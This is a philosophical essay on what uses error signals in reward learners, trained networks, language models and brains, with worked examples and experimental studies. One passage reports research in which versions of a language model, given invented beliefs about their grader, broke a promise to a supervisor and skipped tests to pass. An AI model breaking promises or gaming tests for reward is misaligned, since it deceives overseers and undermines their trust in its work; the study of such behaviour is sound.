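In a machine learning system, we can find what uses an error signal by reading the code and following the number to every operation that receives it. In the cortex, this takes years of recording and stimulation, because nobody has a complete wiring diagram. It is harder to say whether the operation that uses the error is part of the machine learning system, because it often belongs to a separate program that trains the network and plays no role afterwards.

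### Finding the consumer

We can look for the consumer of an error signal in four steps:

1. Locate the vehicle, the state that holds the error.
2. List everything that behaves differently when the value of that state changes.
3. Ask which of those effects explains why evolution, training or people kept the arrangement.
4. Ask whether the mechanism behind that effect belongs to the system under discussion.

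In the simple reward learner, the vehicle is the state that holds δ after the subtraction. Suppose an engineer has added a screen that shows δ. Changing δ from 0.5 to 0.3 changes both the number on the screen and the estimate, which rises by 0.03 instead of 0.05. The update step is the consumer because people kept the routine for the revisions that make the estimate accurate. That step is part of the learner, which here means the whole device that stores and revises the estimate. If a factory kept the device only so that its staff could watch the screen for faulty sensors, the staff would be the consumers.

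The value of the loss, the most obvious candidate for an error signal, may have no consumer in the machine. In the one-weight network, training is meant to reduce the loss, but the weight update uses only the gradient. The loss value is used mostly by engineers, who plot it to see whether training is going well.

The consumer also determines which value of a signal counts as no error. Thomas's *Qualia Optimization* describes a program that adds a constant to every δ and subtracts it again wherever the program uses δ. If the constant is 0.2, a state of 0.7 has the effect of an ordinary δ of 0.5, and learning is unchanged. In the faulty reward learner, nothing subtracts the extra 0.2, so a state of 0.7 is false when the true difference is 0.5.

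### Seven systems

The table applies the procedure to seven systems. Four come from Butlin's *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, a May 2026 talk at UMass Amherst's First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium.

| System | State that holds an error | What uses it | Where the user is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reward learner | δ | The update step | In the learner |
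| Actor-critic system | δ | Two update steps | In the agent, if the agent includes its learning rule |
| Network trained by backpropagation | The output error and the gradient | The backward pass and the weight-update procedure | In the training program |
| Deep Q-network | The error in a predicted action value | The weight-update procedure | In the training program |
| AlphaGo's value network during play | None | Nothing | – |
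| Language model trained by reinforcement, then frozen | None from its training | Nothing | – |
| Transformer trained by algorithm distillation | None, unless it computes one from the rewards in its input | Later layers, if so | In the network |

An actor-critic system has a critic, which estimates how valuable situations are, and an actor, which chooses actions. In the equations Thomas gives, one δ changes both:

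w ← w + α δ ∂v/∂w

θ ← θ + α δ ∂ln π/∂θ

Here w denotes the critic's weights, θ the actor's weights, α the learning rate, v the critic's estimate, and π the probability the actor gave to the action it took. Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.5, the actor has a 0.5 probability of going left, and it goes left and receives a reward of 1, which ends the trial. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a single weight in each part, the critic's estimate rises to 0.55, and the probability of going left rises to about 0.506. Both changes are useful for the same reason, that the outcome was 0.5 better than the critic's estimate. This is a stronger reason to attribute indicative content to δ than there is in the simple learner, where only one mechanism uses it.

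Backpropagation involves two consumers. In the one-weight network, the backward pass uses the output error of −2 to compute the gradient of −4, and the weight-update procedure then uses the gradient to change the weight. The network's own computation from input to output receives neither number.

A deep Q-network, or DQN, learned to play Atari games. For each available action, it outputs an estimate of the reward to come. Suppose it estimates 2 for moving left, the move earns 1, and its best estimate for the next situation is 3. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 1.7, and the weight-update procedure uses it to raise the estimate for moving left. The program stores past moves and learns from random samples of them, so the error may concern a move from many games ago. A different consumer, the mechanism that picks an action, uses the network's outputs, which are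 estimates of reward and not errors. Butlin thinks these estimates are closer to feelings of motivation than to pleasure or displeasure, because they come at the end of the evaluation and do not feed into further thought.

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has a value network that scores positions the game might reach. Butlin notes that during play, without any reward or learning, these scores affect the probability of moves that lead to those positions. The value network's output therefore has a consumer, the search for a good move, but the output is again an estimate rather than an error signal. The search averages the scores, which requires only a running total and a count. Like the averaging machine, it can revise an estimate without a state that represents the difference between the old value and the new score.

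Reinforcement usually comes late in a language model's training. The *RLHF Book* describes the version based on human feedback. Developers first train a model to follow requests. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which scores the language model's answers during a final stage. Suppose an answer scores 0.8 when the training program expected 0.6. The program uses the difference of 0.2 to make the words of that answer more likely. When the developers release the model, they freeze its weights, and nothing computes this difference any more. The frozen model may have evaluative states, which would result from earlier errors rather than signal new ones, although Williams argues that the evidence so far leaves the role of such states open.

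### Butlin's argument about the forward pass

Butlin considers a feedforward network, in which signals travel only from input to output, during model-free training. The network processes an input in a forward pass, which is one run of the computation that turns an input into an output. A reward then arrives, and the training program changes the weights. The forward pass is over by then, so the reward cannot affect how the network processed that input. Butlin quotes a slogan from the researcher Andy Han, "Models don't see reward." If an experience of the input as good or bad would have to arise during the forward pass, the reward does not give the network that experience.

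The argument also applies to an error computed from the reward. Suppose a network outputs 0.5 in response to a tone. The error is 0.5 if the reward is then 1 and −0.5 if it is 0, but the forward pass that produced the output is the same in both cases. A language model may take hundreds of forward passes to produce an answer, but they all finish before the reward model scores the whole answer.

The error affects later forward passes by changing the weights, but the changed weights don't record it. In a network whose single weight is also its estimate, a value of 0.55 could have come from 0.5 and an error of 0.5, or from 0.6 and an error of −0.5. Nothing in the next forward pass distinguishes these histories, so the earlier error has no vehicle there.

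Butlin's argument does not rule out evaluative states that arise within the forward pass, such as AlphaGo's scores, and it does not apply to networks that receive past rewards as part of their input. He sees no reason to think a system must still be learning from rewards to have states that are candidates for valenced experience.

The argument also doesn't show that a network in training has no error signal, because the order of events is the same in animals. When a rat presses a lever, its dopamine neurons signal an error only after the reward arrives, too late to affect that press. Shea still attributes the signal to the rat, because the connections it changes are part of the rat's brain. A different conclusion about the network requires the further premise that whatever changes its weights is not part of it.

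### Is the update procedure part of the system?

The essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* treats the update procedure as separate from the model. It compares reinforcement learning to asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding from those that do and killing the rest. After enough generations the dogs will sit on command, although no dog was ever given a biscuit. The reward corresponds to the breeder's note of which dogs sat, which only the breeder uses.

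The gradient can still have content if the update procedure is outside the system. Suppose a programming mistake reverses the gradient's sign, so that the one-weight network's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The output falls to 0.2, further from the target of 3. This gradient is false, like the reversed signal in the reward learner, but here the training program has misrepresented something, not the network. The network represents an error only if it computes one of its own during the forward pass.

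If the update procedure counts as part of the system, then the system that represents the error is the network together with its training program. That system lasts only as long as training does. Developers who freeze a model remove the consumer of its gradient without changing how it answers questions. A copy of the weights on a phone never had that consumer. Berg, who holds that learning requires feeling, concludes that training already produces experience in AI systems on a large scale. That claim concerns the network and its training program together, and it gives no reason to think that a frozen copy feels anything.

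Some of the disagreement comes from how people use the words "agent" and "model". Reinforcement learning researchers often call the network and its learning rule together "the agent". For example, *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical agent as learning by updating its own parameters. People who write about language models usually use "the model" to mean the trained network. Under these definitions, the agent can use the error even if the model does not.

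Thomas calls the usual boundary around the agent arbitrary and suggests evaluating the entire system instead. But if we include the update procedure because the network could not have learned without it, we would also have to include the reward model, and perhaps the people whose preferences trained it. A narrower reason for including the procedure is that the two keep working together, as a rat's synapses and dopamine neurons do. A robot that revises its weights for as long as it operates would meet this standard. A training program that runs on a company's servers for a few months and is never used with the finished model meets it much less clearly. Even in the robot, the consumer would be one part of a larger system, and we would still need to ask whether the robot itself uses the error.

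### Rewards in the input

Some networks improve at a task without any change to their weights, by using a record of their earlier attempts. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran ordinary reinforcement learning programs on many tasks and saved their histories, from the first clumsy attempts to skilled performance. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict each action from the observations, actions and rewards that came before it. After that they fixed its weights and gave it new tasks, with its own recent attempts as input. (*Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) builds on the same method.)

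In one task, the transformer had to find an invisible goal on a grid of 81 squares. It observed its own coordinates and received a reward of 1 whenever it reached the goal. Its performance improved from attempt to attempt, whereas a transformer trained only on the histories of experts mostly failed to learn. Only the reward indicated where the goal was, so the successful transformer must have used the reward.

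Here the reward has a consumer inside the network, as Butlin accepts. But a reward is not an error. To return to a square where a 1 appeared, the network has to store the square's location, but it need not have predicted any particular reward there.

Wang and colleagues show that a transformer can also compute the error. They proved that, with suitable weights, each layer performs one step of temporal-difference learning on the record of past events in the input. Their equations imply that each past event has a slot that at first holds the reward. After each layer, the slot holds the reward plus a term for the next situation's value, minus the current estimate. Suppose two past trials gave rewards of 1 and 0.6, the estimate starts at 0, there are no later rewards, and each layer moves the estimate by half the average error. After the first layer, the estimate is 0.4 and the two slots hold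 errors of 0.6 and 0.2.

| | Slot for trial 1 | Slot for trial 2 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| After one layer | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| After two layers | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

With more layers, the estimate approaches the average reward of 0.8. The slots are vehicles, and the next layer is their consumer. Wang and colleagues found that small transformers trained only to estimate values came to work this way, provided the training tasks varied enough. That training gives the errors a function, because the weights that compute and use them persisted by producing good estimates. So this frozen network is a good candidate for representing errors, even if we exclude the update procedure that trained it. However, the demonstration covers simplified networks that estimate values, not large models that choose actions.

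Other transformers seem to learn from past rewards without computing such errors. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained one to choose the best action in a new maze, given a record of earlier exploration. It often went straight to a reward that appeared only once in the record, but they found no sign of standard value-based learning. In open grids, it apparently worked out the direction from its position to the goal. In branching mazes, it marked the remembered steps on the route to the reward. The contrast may arise because this transformer was trained to produce actions, while the one Wang and colleagues studied was trained to produce values.

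A network can also compute a useful quantity without using it. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a network that estimates the value of its situation and adds the estimate to its own input. When the researchers kept the estimate but stopped adding it to the input, the part of the network that chose actions could no longer use it, and performance fell.

Large language models may make little use of rewards even when their input contains them. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, gave models their own earlier attempts at programming problems, each with a reward for the share of tests it had passed. The models did better with these attempts than without them, but they improved almost as much when the researchers reversed the rewards, replaced them with random ones or left them out. In another experiment, the researchers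 kept the attempts fixed and changed only the rewards. The true rewards led to better results than reversed rewards, random rewards and having no attempts to read in only 14 of 360 combinations of problem and model. A tie counted against the true rewards, so this figure may understate their effect. The models seemed mainly to imitate what they had read. In tests on one model, showing it earlier attempts without rewards raised the share of new answers that matched one of them from 16.3% to 34.3%.

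*Reward Is Enough* (2025) found that language models did worse without rewards. Its tasks included creative writing and reconstructing the abstracts of papers published after the model's training. Rewards may have mattered more for the abstracts because a model can partly judge a program by reading it but cannot know what an unseen abstract contains. So whether a reward in the input has a consumer may depend on the task as well as the model.

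### Knowing about reward

A language model can also represent reward as a topic, just as it can represent France or photosynthesis. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers during training. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while company leaders wanted honesty, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

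In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the task. A version from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if they said it rewarded honesty. An earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time. Both sets of documents made the earlier version break its promise much less often than before, so they did more than change its beliefs about the grader. But the difference between the effects of the two sets was far larger in the later version.

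The researchers instilled these beliefs by training the copies to predict the next word, so the error signals measured how badly each copy had predicted the text of the documents, not anything about reward. During the test, the model acted on what it had learned about the grader, without receiving a reward or an error. Its belief could be false, and the researchers had in fact made it up. But the belief was about what the grader prefers, not about the gap between a particular reward and an estimate, which is what a reward prediction error is about.

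Reward can also shape a model that has no beliefs about reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult software tests as skipped. The model could do this from habit, without representing the grader. In that case, the training program used errors about reward to produce the habit, but the model represents neither the reward nor the errors.

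A model that represents its grader could produce its own error signal. Suppose it drafts an answer, predicts that the grader would give the draft 0.4 when 0.9 is needed to pass, and rewrites the draft because of the shortfall. If a state in the model holds that shortfall and drives the rewriting, the state has a consumer within the model. The state would be false if the grader would actually have given the draft 0.9. The training program would never receive this signal, and would compute its own error only after the model submitted its final answer.

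## When use by a part counts as use by the agent

The consumer of a dopamine signal may be only the synapses that dopamine strengthens or weakens. The rat, not its synapses, wants food and chooses between levers. If an error must be "used by the agent itself", it is presumably not enough for one of the agent's parts to respond to it. The additional requirement could be modest, or strict enough to exclude most animals.

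### People and their parts

In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), Dennett distinguished two levels at which we can explain what people do. Suppose a woman snatches her hand off a hot stove. At the personal level, she does so because it hurts. At the subpersonal level, nerve endings in her skin fire and circuits in her spinal cord make her arm muscles contract. Dennett argued that personal-level explanations soon reach a limit. She does nothing further to tell that it hurts, so explaining more requires studying her nervous system. Some philosophers reserve the personal level for beings who can reflect and take responsibility, but cognitive scientists usually apply it to whole animals too.

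In 1978 the philosopher Stephen Stich distinguished beliefs from subdoxastic states. People can usually report a belief and combine it with almost any other belief to draw a conclusion. A subdoxastic state helps to produce beliefs, but the person can't report it and it combines with few other states. Suppose a woman's language system stores a certain grammatical rule, and she believes that if English has that rule, Noam Chomsky is mistaken. If she also believed that English has the rule, she would conclude that he is mistaken. The stored rule never leads her to that conclusion, although she relies on it whenever she speaks.

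Unlike Stich, who was classifying states, Dennett was classifying explanations. *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* (2023) argues that we should stay close to Dennett's intentions and apply his distinction to representational items, such as descriptions, rather than to things in the world. On that reading, no brain state is subpersonal in itself, and the same state could appear in both personal and subpersonal explanations. For error signals, it is therefore more useful to ask, as Stich does, what else in the system a state can affect.

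### Five requirements

"Use by the agent" could mean at least five things, from the least demanding to the most:

1. **Functional use:** some part of the system has the function of responding to the error.
2. **Contribution to behaviour:** that response helps the whole system to pursue its goals by acting.
3. **Availability:** many of the system's processes can use the error, including planning.
4. **Integration:** the response to the error depends on the system's beliefs and aims.
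5. **Recognition:** the system represents the error as its own.

Millikan's theory of content requires only functional use. Shea's 2018 theory comes closer to requiring a contribution to behaviour, because its task functions are outcomes that the whole system brings about. Stich's account of belief suggests availability and integration. Carruthers requires something like recognition for metacognition.

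In immune regulation, T cells fighting an infection release a protein called interleukin-2, and regulatory T cells respond to it by restraining the others. We could treat the amount above the resting level as an error signal meaning that the immune response is stronger than it should be, though it might only indicate how strong the response is. The signal has a functional use, because the regulatory cells use it to protect the body's own tissues, but it does not guide anything the animal does. Some other immune signals do reach the brain, where they make a sick animal rest and eat less.

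The answer depends largely on which system we take to be the agent. Baker and colleagues count any system with basic goals and actions as an agent, such as a rat or a self-driving car. By that definition, someone could argue that the immune system is itself an agent whose goal is to destroy germs. The protein would then contribute to the immune system's behaviour but not to the animal's.

A spinal reflex contributes to the animal's behaviour. If you hold out a cup while someone fills it, the added weight stretches a muscle in your arm. Sensors in the muscle fire faster, and neurons in the spinal cord make the muscle contract. The signal indicates, roughly, that the muscle is longer than it was set to be, and the response helps you hold the cup still. You cannot decide to switch the reflex off. Signals from the same sensors also travel to the brain, where they help you sense the position of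 your arm, so some of the information is available for planning.

Habits are a less clear case of use by the agent. Rats that have pressed a lever for food many hundreds of times often keep pressing after researchers have made the food repulsive to them, whereas rats with less training press less. On a common account, dopamine signals built up the tendency to press, which no longer depends on whether the rat wants the food. The errors have contributed to the whole animal's behaviour, but their effects are poorly integrated with its present aims. Because dopamine reaches much of the brain, δ may also be available to other processes, though it is uncertain whether planning is one of them.

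### An error that works against the agent's aim

In these cases the part and the animal usually work toward the same result. *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation* (Mazzoni and Krakauer, 2006) reports an experiment that put them in conflict. Eighteen people moved a cursor on a screen by turning their wrist. Eight targets formed a ring around the starting point, 45° apart, and on each trial one of them became a bull's-eye. After ordinary practice, the researchers rotated the cursor's path 45° counterclockwise. One group made two movements and missed by about 45° both times. The researchers then explained the rotation and told this group to aim at the next target clockwise, so that the rotation would carry the cursor to the bull's-eye.

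The strategy immediately cut the errors to almost zero. But as participants kept using it, the cursor drifted away from the bull's-eye towards the neighbouring target. The researchers then told them to drop the strategy and aim straight at the bull's-eye, with the rotation still on. Participants missed by 19° on average instead of 45°, so their movements had already adapted to much of the rotation. When the researchers turned the rotation off, participants missed in the opposite direction.

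A second group faced the same rotation without a strategy. Over the first 24 movements, adaptation averaged 34.9% in this group and 30.4% in the group with the strategy, a difference that was not statistically significant. Later, the group without the strategy adapted more. In a control test with no rotation, people in the strategy group aimed at the neighbouring target and then stopped within one movement, so continued use of the strategy did not cause their later misses.

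In interviews afterwards, everyone who had used the strategy said they were frustrated at getting worse. None of them knew that their movements were becoming more accurate with respect to the neighbouring target.

Mazzoni and Krakauer explain the drift with a forward model, a mechanism that predicts the result of a movement from the motor command. When people aimed at the neighbouring target, the forward model predicted that the cursor would go there. The cursor went to the bull's-eye instead. The person succeeded, but the prediction was wrong by 45°, and the motor system adapted to reduce the difference.

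In *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning*, Taylor and Ivry (2011) turned this explanation into a mathematical model with two errors. The target error is the gap between the cursor and the bull's-eye, and the aiming error is the gap between the cursor and where the person aimed. In one simulation, each movement corrects 2% of the aiming error. On the first movement with the strategy, the target error is 0° and the aiming error is 45°, so the next movement shifts by 0.9° clockwise. The cursor now misses the bull's-eye by 0.9°, the aiming error is 44.1°, and the following movement shifts by another 0.88°. After 20 corrections, the cursor misses by about 15°. If the person never changed their aim, the cursor would end up at the neighbouring target.

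Taylor and Ivry also simulated a version of the model in which the target error drives the adaptation. It predicted no drift, because the strategy makes the target error zero from the start. We therefore need to know which error the motor system is correcting in order to predict what people do.

In Taylor and Ivry's own experiment, 30 participants each made 320 movements using the strategy, nearly four times as many as in the original study. In the group that could see the neighbouring targets throughout, the drift peaked at about 15°, but by the end people missed by only 0.3° on average. Taylor and Ivry infer that the growing target error had led participants to change their aim, and a few reported doing so. When the researchers switched the rotation off and asked this group to aim straight at the bull's-eye without seeing the cursor, the group missed by 19°. The automatic adaptation had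 evidently continued while a change of aim compensated for it. In a group with no neighbouring targets, the drift peaked at only 3°, perhaps because the aiming error is less certain without a landmark.

The cursor's position enters two comparisons, and a different mechanism uses each result. People noticed the target error, disliked it and tried to reduce it. *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention* describes strategy use in such experiments as practical reasoning that leads to conscious intentions. The aiming error seems to affect only the calibration of movements.

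The drift shows that people learn as if from an aiming error, but it does not prove that a separate state holds the error, any more than the averaging machine's behaviour would. *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution* also argues that an unconscious process, as well as conscious reasoning, contributes to people's choice of aim. To look for this process, the researchers delayed the sight of the cursor by 1.5 seconds, which earlier work had found to eliminate nearly all of the automatic recalibration. The same feedback may therefore come too late for one consumer but not for another.

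The recalibration is not a malfunction. *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment* gives the example of a basketball player who must keep producing the same force as their muscles tire. The player normally wants the ball to go where they aim, so correcting the aiming error also serves their goal. In Mazzoni and Krakauer's rotation task, correcting that error worked against the person's goal. On a historical theory, the aiming-error signal therefore still has the function of helping the person to act successfully, even while it makes them miss.

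| Error signal | Functional use | Contribution to behaviour | Availability | Integration | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive immune response | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Stretched muscle in a reflex | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| δ behind a habit | Yes | Yes | Uncertain | Little | No |
| Aiming error | Yes | Normally | No | Little | No |
| Target error | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |

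The aiming error is slightly integrated because it depends on where the person intends to aim. It does not depend on why they aim there. If it did, the drift would have stopped.

Recognizing an error as one's own seems too demanding a test of use. The researchers had told people that the apparatus caused their first two misses. Someone who went on blaming the apparatus could still see each miss, reason about it and change their aim. Such recognition matters more for regret or responsibility. It also requires the system to tell its own errors from those of others, which it might not do if it used the same state for both.

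### Does the brain contain receivers?

Even functional use is hard to establish in a brain if a consumer has to meet strict conditions for being a receiver. In 2012 the philosopher Rosa Cao set two such conditions. A receiver must be competent, meaning able to gain rewards from its surroundings by acting on the signals it gets, and it must be somewhat flexible in how it responds. A single neuron meets neither condition well. Hutto and Myin, in *Evolving Enactivism*, quote Cao's suggestion that if the receiving part of a neuron represented anything, it would be something like "I'm active! I'm active!" Cao compares the neuron to the man in John Searle's Chinese room, who follows rules for answering Chinese messages without understanding them. On Cao's view, brain areas may handle a minimal kind of content, but only the whole organism is flexible and competent enough for a richer kind.

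By this standard, if anything receives the message that a reward exceeded an estimate by 0.5, it is the rat rather than the synapses that respond to dopamine. The synapses get no food by changing correctly, and each can do little in response to dopamine except change.

Choosing a larger or smaller unit does not obviously help. In *Signaling in the Brain*, Cao considers whether synapses, or brain cells other than neurons, would make better senders and receivers than neurons do. In *Sender-Receiver Systems Within and Between Organisms*, Godfrey-Smith (2013) argues that the roles overlap inside an organism. When one vervet calls to another, we can easily separate the caller, the call and the hearer. In a brain, each stage of processing uses activity in the stages before it, and the activity we would call the signal is often also part of the sender.

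Memory raises a similar problem. A diary is a clear case of sending a message to oneself, because someone writes in it and later reads it. Many neuroscientists deny that the brain stores memories in this way. They think experience leaves traces that usefully change later behaviour although nothing reads them, which Godfrey-Smith calls "write-activate memory". Randy Gallistel and Adam King argue instead that the brain must have a memory it can both write to and read from. If the traces are never read, an estimate stored in synapses is less like an entry on a chart than it seemed, and the case for saying that δ corrects a representation is weaker.

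Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, treat being a receiver as a matter of degree. Not everything downstream of a signal is a receiver, and neurons create new patterns of activity as well as passing messages along. But hormones are quite similar to signals between animals in how the body produces and receives them. Dopamine may be an intermediate case, because it is a chemical that some cells release and many others respond to, but it acts within the same network that computes the error. Planer and Godfrey-Smith also warn that people are "enthusiastic sign-detectors" who readily describe marginal cases in terms that fit only clear ones.

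These doubts count most against theories that need a separate producer and consumer. Shea's 2018 theory does not need them, and Artiga's *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations* proposes extending teleosemantics with a wider range of signalling models from evolutionary game theory. Hutto and Myin instead accept what Cao says about single neurons and apply it to all brain activity, concluding that no part of the brain sends or receives content of any kind. Cao's argument allows brain areas some minimal content, so Hutto and Myin rely on their separate objections to teleosemantics to rule it out.

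Buckner avoids the problem by assigning his forward-looking content to whole agents. This follows the comparative psychologists whose disputes he wants to settle, since they ask what an animal, rather than one of its cells, takes something to be. He also cites Mark Rowlands's proposal that some indeterminacy in teleosemantics comes from confusing two kinds of function. A cell in the visual system may have the function of detecting edges, while the animal has the function of finding things that help it survive.

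The same idea might ease the disagreement about saccharin. The subtraction step could have the function of responding to unexpected sweetness, while the rat has the function of finding nourishment. A positive δ after a sip of saccharin would then be true as a signal within the learning mechanism, even though the rat has been misled about the drink. But we would have to specify whether we mean the content of δ for the learning mechanism or for the rat.

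Buckner grants that predictive learning may also operate independently in subsystems, and gives motor representations as an example. The drift in Mazzoni and Krakauer's experiment looks like such a case, because recalibration reduced the error in one subsystem's predictions but increased the error that the person was trying to avoid.

### Merely computed, or represented by a part?

Someone might conclude that the aiming error is merely computed, because the person cannot report it, reason about it or bring it under the control of their aims. One argument for this is that we attribute content to make sense of what agents do. People's beliefs about the rotation explain why they aimed at the neighbouring target. The aiming error explains the drift only as something that happened to them, as tired muscles might explain a weak throw. Max Bennett and Peter Hacker object more generally that only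 a whole person or animal can judge or be mistaken, so it is a confusion to say that part of a brain does either.

Suppose a fault in the forward model makes it predict a cursor position 5° away from where the person is aiming. The cursor goes exactly where they aimed, but the signal indicates an error of 5°, and the next movement is worse. The person believed nothing false, so if misrepresentation requires someone to be mistaken, the signal did not misrepresent anything.

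But a fuel gauge can be wrong without judging anything, and attributing content to a signal does not imply that the part using it makes judgements. The false aiming error explains why the movement got worse, just as a false δ explains a bad estimate. The correction would have helped if there had been a gap of 5°, but there was none. The comparison with tired muscles also leaves out what the signal is about. Tired muscles are not about anything, whereas Taylor and Ivry's simulations could reproduce the drift only when the signal concerned the aim rather than the bull's-eye. A sceptic about all such content can still treat the aiming error as one more variable, but could do the same with δ, and neither move depends on what the person can report.

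Spinal injuries provide another reason to doubt that a signal must be available for planning to have content. After the spinal cord is completely severed, stretching a leg muscle can still trigger its reflex, although no signal from the leg reaches the brain. The circuit in the cord uses the signal much as it did before. If content required availability for planning, the injury would have removed the signal's content by cutting a pathway that the reflex does not use. Perhaps the signal never had content because it is as simple as a firing pin, but it was just as simple before the injury, so this would not show that content requires availability.

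Requiring integration for all content would also, oddly, rule out some explanations of false beliefs. Stich's subdoxastic states help to produce beliefs. For example, early visual states may lead someone to believe falsely that a step is shallow. If those states could not represent depth, we could not explain the false belief by saying that the visual system had misrepresented the step.

A signal that fails the more demanding requirements may therefore still represent error rather than merely being computed. The mechanism that calibrates movements can represent the aiming error even if the person does not, just as a training program can represent an error that the network it trains does not. But the signal must contribute to behaviour, because on Shea's theory an error signal that never affects what the system does has no content.

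An error can therefore be represented twice. Suppose the researchers had shown participants a running record of their aiming errors. The participants could then have talked about these errors, worked out why they were drifting and planned around them. But they would have been using a new representation, formed by reading the record. They would have had no more access than before to the signal that recalibrates their movements. Similarly, a woman who learns a grammatical rule in a linguistics class does not gain access to the rule her language system already uses.

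## Testing for represented error: decoding and intervention

A researcher who records a network's internal activity can often read errors from it, even if the network makes no use of them. The usual tool is a linear probe, a formula that predicts some quantity from the network's activations, the numbers its units produce. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

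Each x is an activation, each w is its weight in the probe, and b is a constant. The researcher finds the weights that predict best on one set of examples, then tests the formula on new ones. If it still predicts well, the quantity is decodable. The weights also define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the prediction rises as activity moves in that direction.

A linear probe can do very little processing, so when it succeeds, the network has often done most of the computation. Errors are an exception because a linear probe can subtract. Suppose a network holds the reward in one unit and the estimate in another but, like the averaging machine, never compares them. A probe with weights of 1 and −1 will predict the error δ perfectly, even though only the probe does the subtraction.

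Large networks also have a huge number of activations to search. Landau and Keren report a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible chance correlations between activations and a target property grows with model size.

### From information to use

Baker and colleagues distinguish four aspects of representation. A state carries information about something if the two correlate. The information is useful if it bears on the system's goals. The texture of a maze's walls is usually irrelevant to a rat looking for food, but it is useful if the rat wants to climb out. Information is in a usable format if later stages could readily extract it. The signals leaving the eye contain information about which object is in view, but the brain must process them further before it can act on that information. Finally, the system uses a state if the state affects what happens downstream, immediately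 or later through memory.

Baker and colleagues use these aspects to sort research into three levels. At Level 1, any state that carries information counts as a representation. Level 2 requires useful information, a usable format or both, and Level 3 requires that the system use the information. They do not rank the levels, because each suits different research. Linear decoding is typical of Level 2, since researchers who use it assume that the decoded quantity matters to the system and that later stages could extract it about as easily as the probe does. The averaging machine's error can pass at Level 2, because it would be useful for learning and a single subtraction would extract it, but it fails at Level 3.

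The philosopher Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) proposes three criteria for whether a pattern of activations in a language model represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information in its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. The last criterion matters most here, because a consumer-based theory specifies the conditions in which an error signal would be false, and an experimenter can try to create them.

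### A sequence of tests

To find out whether a network uses a state, researchers change that state. They can steer the network by adding a multiple of a chosen direction to its activations, or ablate the direction by removing the activations' component along it. For example, if two activations are 3 and 4 and the direction involves only the first, steering by 2 gives 5 and 4, while ablation gives 0 and 4.

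For an error signal, Harding's criteria suggest five steps. The table applies them to the simple reward learner with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Step | In the reward learner | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Decode the error | Predict δ from internal states on new trials | There may be no state for the error |
| Separate it from similar quantities | Vary the estimate while the reward stays at 1 | The state may be about reward, surprise or difficulty |
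| Intervene | Change the state from 0.5 to 0.3 | Perhaps nothing uses the state |
| Check the correction | The estimate should rise by 0.03 instead of 0.05 | The state may affect behaviour in some other way |
| Induce a false error | Set the state to 0.5 when the estimate and reward are both 1, and the estimate should rise to 1.05 | The consumer may not treat the state as an error |

The trials must separate the error from other quantities. If the estimate never changes, a probe for the reward is also a probe for δ. The experimenter therefore needs trials with the same error but different rewards, such as an estimate of 0 with a reward of 0.5 and an estimate of 0.5 with a reward of 1. To separate error from surprise, the experimenter can compare rewards of 0 and 1 when the estimate is 0.5, since they are equally surprising but produce errors of opposite sign. Difficulty can also be confused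 with error, because success at a hard problem tends to exceed expectations, so some easy problems must produce large errors too.

Language models pose an extra difficulty because they read and write about mistakes. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system, it could represent either *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. Similarly, a direction associated with failure might be active because the model has failed or because it is reading about someone else's failure.

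The last two steps are the most demanding. A correction should apply to the estimate for the action just taken, have the same sign as the error, and outlast the intervention. Steinberg and colleagues came close to inducing a false error in rats by stimulating dopamine neurons as the animals received an expected reward.

### Temporal-difference errors in Llama

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum et al., 2025) provides the most direct evidence for an error signal in a large language model. The researchers had Meta's Llama 3 70B play a simple game for points. In each round, a first choice of left or right led to an apple or an orange but earned nothing, and a second choice then earned points. Llama played 30 rounds in each of 100 experiments, with random choices in the first seven. Its weights never changed, but its prompt contained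 a record of the earlier rounds, and it often learned the best choices. A smaller version of Llama did no better than chance.

A simple learning program that used temporal-difference errors fitted Llama's choices better than one that considered only immediate rewards (2,729 against 2,864, where lower is better). This suggests that Llama took future points into account when it made the first choice.

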